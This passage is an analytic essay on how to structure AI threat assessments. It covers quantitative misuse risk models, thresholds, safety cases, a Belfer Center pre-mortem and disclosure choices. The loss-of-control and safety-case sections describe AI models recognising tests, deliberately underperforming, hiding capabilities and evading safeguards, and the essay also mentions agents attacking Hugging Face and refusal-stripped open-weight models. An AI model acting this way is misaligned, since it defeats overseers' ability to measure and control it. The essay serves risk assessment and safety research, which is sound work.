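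The recent warnings are also not fully independent of one another. MI5 works closely with the AI Security Institute, and Metreweli said MI6 was "with the labs". If a developer tells three agencies that its new model is dangerous and each issues a warning, all three warnings rest on the developer's evidence. This is less of a problem where the institute has tested a model itself, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities.

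Politics can lead agencies to emphasize or downplay the danger of AI in public. The American government sees AI largely as a contest with China, so its agencies have a reason to stress competition. British spy chiefs have a reason to stress danger because their government wants an international agreement on AI safety. The two countries share a great deal of intelligence, so secret evidence is unlikely to explain all of the difference in tone. The difference largely disappears on cyberattacks, on which they issued a joint statement.

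Even a single agency's wording can mislead. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that recent discoveries by AI companies posed "a significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive information. It later said that AI did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat to those systems, as LBC's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI* reports. Both statements can be true, since a serious threat need not be immediate, but someone who heard only the first might have expected banks to fail within days.

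Official warnings are most useful when they can be checked against later events. In 2024 McCallum said that Russia and Iran were determined to cause mayhem in Britain, and the Morning Star complained that the public could not see the evidence. By October 2026 the police had made more than 50 arrests in operations linked to Iran, which put some of the claim before the courts, though arrests are not convictions. McCallum's statement that terrorists have tried to exploit AI could be tested the same way if prosecutors bring one of those cases to trial.

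## How a threat assessment should be structured

Outsiders can check a warning about AI only if it names a harm, identifies who or what would cause it and covers a definite period. Engineers who assess nuclear power stations and aircraft have long worked this way, and researchers have begun to adapt their methods to AI. Together, the published methods amount to seven steps:

1. Name the harm and how large it would have to be.
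2. Name the actor or the AI system that would cause it.
3. Break the path to the harm into stages.
4. Estimate each stage without AI and then with it.
5. Add safeguards and other defences.
6. State the period the assessment covers and how confident the assessor is.
7. List the signs that would change the verdict.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, gives the fullest account of how to put numbers on such a path. The method calculates risk by multiplying the number of people or groups who would try, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage a successful attempt does. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks.

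### From a named harm to a list of stages

The harms an assessor chooses to count can decide the verdict before any risk is estimated. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional terrorist attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Two assessors who agree on every fact could still reach opposite verdicts if one counts only disasters with more than a million deaths, which leaves out conventional attacks, and the other uses California's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, which includes them.

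To choose which attacks to study, Murray and colleagues list possible actors, targets and types of attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, which they narrow down by asking which have happened before, which are plausible and where AI would help most. Past attacks are a useful guide to what terrorists are likely to try. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have usually preferred technologies that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and that speculative worst cases often shape predictions about AI. An assessor should therefore ask why a group would choose an engineered virus over a rifle. But if AI made some sophisticated methods cheap and accessible, terrorists would be drawn to them for the same reasons.

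Inferring future risks only from past experience also misses events that have never happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call this the Lucretius problem. They propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios, then estimate their risk much as an insurance underwriter would. Murray and colleagues accept that their own selection favours familiar scenarios. They argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the 12 months they forecast, but this argument would not hold for a 20-year forecast.

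Naming a particular AI system instead of "AI" also helps. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a workshop where experts considered one defined use of AI in biosurveillance (monitoring for disease outbreaks). The groups found this system not particularly useful for designing dangerous pathogens, the use of AI that public debate centred on at the time. They worried more that someone could feed it false data to set off false alarms, either to distract from a real attack or to make people stop trusting the system. A general assessment of "AI and biology" would probably have missed this risk and recommended the wrong defences.

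The assessor then divides the path into stages. Short, specific stages are easier to estimate and show where an attacker is most likely to fail. But experts who estimate small stages may each have a different attack in mind, and every division leaves out routes that nobody thought of. When an attacker has a choice of routes, leaving one out makes the risk look too low. If one way into a building works 30% of the time and an independent second way works 20% of the time, an intruder who tries both gets in 44% of the time, but an assessor who missed the second way would estimate 30%. Murray and colleagues stop dividing once an expert can reasonably estimate each stage.

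### Estimating each stage with and without AI

The estimate without AI comes mostly from past cases. For the estimate with AI, Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are cheap to run and have results for many models. They choose test tasks of increasing difficulty and ask experts, for each task, how likely a criminal group would be to get through a given stage of an attack if it had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Once the experts have answered for about five tasks, an analyst can convert a new model's score into a probability.

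The result depends on a few people's opinions, even though it looks like a measurement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, invited 20 experts to make estimates of this kind. Only seven answered every question, and some understood the questions differently from the others. The study concluded that the models of the time might raise a cybercrime group's chance of success by 5–10%.

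Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review would catch bad estimates. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This shows that a careful reviewer can spot a planted error, but the test involved only one expert and does not show that the other nine figures were right.

Building one such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the team has also asked AI models to act as the experts. The AI estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. Using AI estimates could save a lot of time in assessing cyberattacks, but an assessor should be reluctant to use them for loss of control, where the question is whether AI models are reliable.

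### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over ten years, terrorist groups make 20 attempts at a certain kind of attack that could kill thousands of people. Each attempt has to get through a preparation stage, a production stage and a delivery stage, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The expected number of successes is

20 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04.

On average, one success would occur in every 25 such decades. Suppose AI doubles the chance of getting through the production stage, and then also leads to twice as many attempts.

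| | Attempts | Preparation | Production | Delivery | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| AI helps with production | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| AI also doubles attempts | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

AI has quadrupled the expected number of successes by helping with only one stage, where four out of five attempts still fail. The chance of at least one success in the decade rises from about 4% to about 15%.

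The assessment should then account for defences. Suppose the developer's safeguards deny AI's help to half of the 40 attempts. Those 20 contribute 0.04 and the other 20 contribute 0.08, so the total is 0.12. The safeguards remove only a quarter of the risk, because the groups they block still try without AI. A defence that halved the chance of successful delivery for everyone, with or without AI, would bring the total down to 0.08. Comparing defences in this way can show a government where to spend its money even if the total is uncertain, which is one of the best reasons to do the calculation.

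### How the calculation can mislead

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the right answer only if each one describes the attempts that passed the earlier stages. Using averages over all attempts can produce an estimate that is far off. Suppose skilled groups make two of the original 20 attempts, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, and unskilled groups make the other 18, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which give 0.04 expected successes. But the skilled groups account for about 0.39 expected successes and the unskilled ones for less than 0.01, so the correct total is about 0.4, ten times as high.

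Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake by asking experts for the probability of each stage given that the earlier stages succeeded. They acknowledge that their model omits other connections. For example, more people may try an attack as it becomes more likely to work.

A guess can distort the estimate as much as a correlation can. Suppose good evidence supports the first two probabilities, but the 0.1 for delivery is a guess, and the assessor thinks 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely. Without AI, the expected number of successes could then be 0.004, 0.04 or 0.2. Their average is about 0.08, so uncertainty about one stage has raised the estimate as much as AI's help with production did. To account for this uncertainty, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range as well as a best guess, then run the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The ratio between the rows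 of the table is more reliable than any single row, because doubling the probability of production doubles the total whichever value for delivery is right.

The damage from a successful attack is often the least certain estimate. If nine in ten successful attacks would kill 100 people and the tenth would kill a million, the average is about 100,000 deaths, a thousand times the typical figure. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling the rare, extreme cases separately.

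### How much risk is too much

A risk threshold is the level above which risk is unacceptable. Under the American aviation guidance that Murray and colleagues cite, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines these as levels of ability at which access to a model would significantly help somebody cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Thresholds have the advantage that developers can test for them before a release. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that thresholds use capability as a substitute for the likelihood and severity of harm, and that developers compare their models with different baselines. In the invented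 example, a test of the model might show that it doubles the chance of successful production, but not that twice as many groups had decided to try, which added even more to the expected number of successes.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed them. Words such as "significantly" are too vague for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance. The framework describes severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no probability above which that harm would be unacceptable.

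A threshold must also specify whether it applies to the total risk or only to the risk AI adds. Suppose a government would accept at most 0.05 expected successes over the decade, and AI's help at production raises the expected number from 0.04 to 0.08. That help would be unacceptable if the limit applied to the total, but acceptable if it applied only to the 0.04 that AI adds. Both rules are defensible, but a developer who could choose between them after seeing the results would have a strong incentive to choose the more lenient one.

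### Why loss of control does not fit the calculation

Murray and colleagues think their method could also cover loss of control, because it too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. The steps are much easier to describe than to quantify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes them for both sudden and gradual loss of control, and RAND's four conditions for extinction serve a similar purpose.

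Terrorists have attacked people for well over a century, so an analyst can count their attempts and failures. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems trying to escape human control, and it is unclear what counts as one attempt. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which an analyst could count as 700 attempts, or as one because the agents shared information and acted together. Murray and colleagues also note that loss of control has no baseline without AI, so an analyst can't compare the risk with and without AI, the comparison that makes the misuse calculation useful.

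The system may also adapt to the assessment. Terrorists adapt to defences too, but an AI model, unlike them, supplies most of the data on which the assessment relies, through its behaviour in tests. A model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over, or deliberately perform badly to seem less capable. Murray and colleagues point out that such underperformance would make every estimate based on the tests too low at once, and that its probability, if estimated honestly, would outweigh everything else in the calculation. Publishing an assessment could make matters worse if developers later trained models on text that included it.

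Finally, the risk changes with each model. In the terrorism example, it makes some sense to assume that the groups and obstacles will stay similar for ten years. But a ten-year average for loss of control would combine today's models with successors that might be far more capable, so it would not accurately describe the risk from either.

### Arguing that a system is safe

Developers can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies already write them for aircraft, medical devices and defence software. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes inability, trustworthiness and control arguments, which correspond respectively to the capability, propensity and opportunity that any AI system needs to cause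 deaths.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system lacks the capability | Testers did not discover everything it can do |
| Trustworthiness | It has the capability but lacks the propensity | It behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Control | Safeguards deny it the opportunity | It is better at evading them than the people who tested them |

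One sound argument would be enough, because a catastrophe requires all three conditions. But it is hard to know whether an argument is sound, so a good safety case also lists the objections to each one, which safety engineers call "defeaters". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists them for an example company called RobotCorp. One is that a model might recognise test conditions and adjust its behaviour. Another is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give the deployed system a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked. The paper rates both as serious objections to the inability argument, leaves them unresolved, and finds a strong case for dropping that argument and relying on control.

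Control arguments are less vulnerable to deception by the model, because testers can attack the safeguards themselves and see what gets through. But this works only if the testers are at least as good at attacking as the model. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that this assumption becomes hard to defend once a system's abilities are comparable to those of human experts, and that inability arguments will eventually fail too. Safety cases for very advanced systems would then have to rely on trustworthiness, but the evidence for trustworthiness is weak at present. METR, for example, relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities when it agreed with Anthropic's verdict of low risk.

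The claims in a threat assessment should also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers example claims that developers could adapt. Under arguments about limited capability, it includes both the claim that a system could not cause serious harm however people modified it and the claim that training makes the system refuse forbidden requests. The second claim is about propensity. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be capable of explaining it, and somebody who can retrain the model may be able to remove the refusal. A developer who treats refusals as evidence of limited capability will make the safety case look stronger than it is.

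Confidence in an argument also falls quickly as it depends on more claims. If a safety case has ten essential claims that are independent and each 95% certain, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) considers the objection that safety cases may not provide enough confidence in time, which could delay releases or lead developers to ignore their commitments. It replies that even an incomplete argument helps people judge a decision. That is true, but if the best available argument leaves a 40% chance that an essential claim is false, delaying the release may be right.

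### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Both methods are more useful if they produce predictions that later events can prove wrong. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work out how it happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues, applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center published the paper on 15 October 2026. It examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, outlines two hypothetical scenarios, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

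Casper discussed the work in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The pre-mortem counts a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, much the same threshold as in California's law. Some of Casper's expectations are much easier to test than others. They distinguish open-weight models, which anyone can download, from closed-weight models, whose developers control all access.

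| What Casper expects | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed-weight one | The attackers used a well-safeguarded closed-weight model |
| Open-weight models will stay about six months behind closed-weight ones | The gap widens or closes |
| An open-weight model may match Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking by around Christmas 2026 | No open-weight model does so by then |
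| There are credible risks of a major event within months, or a year or two, if not now | Hardly anything, since a credible risk may not come true |
| Something will eventually happen | Nothing, because there is no deadline |

The developer of a closed-weight model can filter hazardous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor inputs and outputs, and restrict suspicious users. Most of these measures no longer apply once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model. Casper estimates that retraining one to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful abilities costs at most a few thousand dollars. He also says that a search of Hugging Face finds 15,000 models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests.

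However, the expectation is testable only if somebody defines "poorly safeguarded" beforehand. If terrorists killed 60 people with the help of a closed-weight model, critics would say its safeguards must have been poor, and the attack would seem to confirm the expectation whatever the developer had done. Listing the required safeguards in advance would solve this.

Predictions about how the first attack will occur also can't be tested until one happens, and they don't show how likely an attack is. Even a correct prediction might reveal little about danger to life, since a cyberattack that cost two billion dollars but hurt nobody would count as a major event. So an assessment also needs earlier signs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete, observable triggers, such as AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.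 For the invented terrorism example, the signs might include a laboratory trial in which AI tripled the rate of successful production, or a year in which police uncovered ten attempts instead of the expected two.

### Numbers or words

Murray and colleagues prefer numerical predictions because they are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the yearly figures hardly change, its makers have to look for the mistake, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" fits almost any result. They admit that real figures are hard to interpret because attacks and AI models are both changing quickly.

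*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) expresses likelihood in words rather than numbers. It concludes that more conflict of the kind it studies is "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It also judges, with low confidence, that there is a "realistic possibility" that AI-enabled coordination will contribute. Separating likelihood from confidence is good practice, and using words avoids making a guess look precise. But the phrases describe only how likely the harm is to increase, not by how much, so a reader cannot tell whether to expect a 5% rise or a tenfold one.

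*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that a decision-maker learns little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change the probability. Whether to use numbers or broad categories depends on the evidence. For misuse, an assessor can usually give a range for each stage and show how a defence would change the total. For loss of control, broad categories with reasons are more honest than numerical estimates, as long as the assessor defines them.

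### One rating or several

A single rating can hide important differences between test results, though it is convenient for a developer or government that has to make a single decision about releasing a model. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gives AI companies both an overall score for systemic risk and separate scores, where higher means safer behaviour. Google scores 97.2 on a test of direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, the best of nine companies, but 24.6 on a test of requests specific enough to be operationally useful. Its combined score for these weapons is 60.9, which suggests mediocre performance on every test.

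A threat assessment should rate misuse and loss of control separately, because they call for different countermeasures and nobody could tell from an overall rating of "medium" which to use. A model should have to pass on each rating, so that a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another.

The two risks can still interact. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) includes a case study of a safety case that covers both dangerous weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's aims. A deceptive model might hide its knowledge of weapons during tests, so anyone assessing misuse has to know how far to trust the test results.

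### Who should make the assessment

Developers know their systems best but have a stake in how they are assessed. *Managing extreme AI risks* proposes that developers should have to prove that their plans keep risks acceptable, while governments set the thresholds, employ outside auditors and hold developers liable if their safety claims are false. The paper also argues that auditors need access to a model's inner workings from the start of development, which is far more access than METR had for its October review.

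Assessing misuse also requires information that neither developers nor auditors have. A developer can find out how much a model helps at each stage, but intelligence agencies and the police know far more about how many groups are trying to cause harm. In the worked example, the number of attempts mattered as much as the help from AI. Britain's new AI Threat Assessment Centre, which has both AI and law-enforcement specialists, could combine the two kinds of information.

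### How much to publish

Publishing a threat assessment lets outsiders check it, but the details might help an attacker. In 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, tested whether chatbots would help plan terrorist attacks. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Kevin Walsh, one of the office's directors, as saying there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the findings at all. The office decided to publish them, and Walsh compared staying silent to putting one's head in the sand.

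An assessment can often be published in part. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* describes a study of 27 AI models in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism replaced the names of compounds and the details of procedures with general descriptions but left the pattern of results visible. An assessor of misuse could similarly publish the harm, the period, the overall range and the signs to watch for, but show the stages of an attack only to vetted reviewers, because the stages reveal where attackers usually fail.

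If assessors publish the exact scenarios they use to test for loss of control, developers may train a later model on text that includes them. The model may then recognise the scenarios, and the test will no longer show how it behaves elsewhere. Assessors can reduce this risk by keeping the scenarios private and publishing how they chose them, how many they ran and what the model did.
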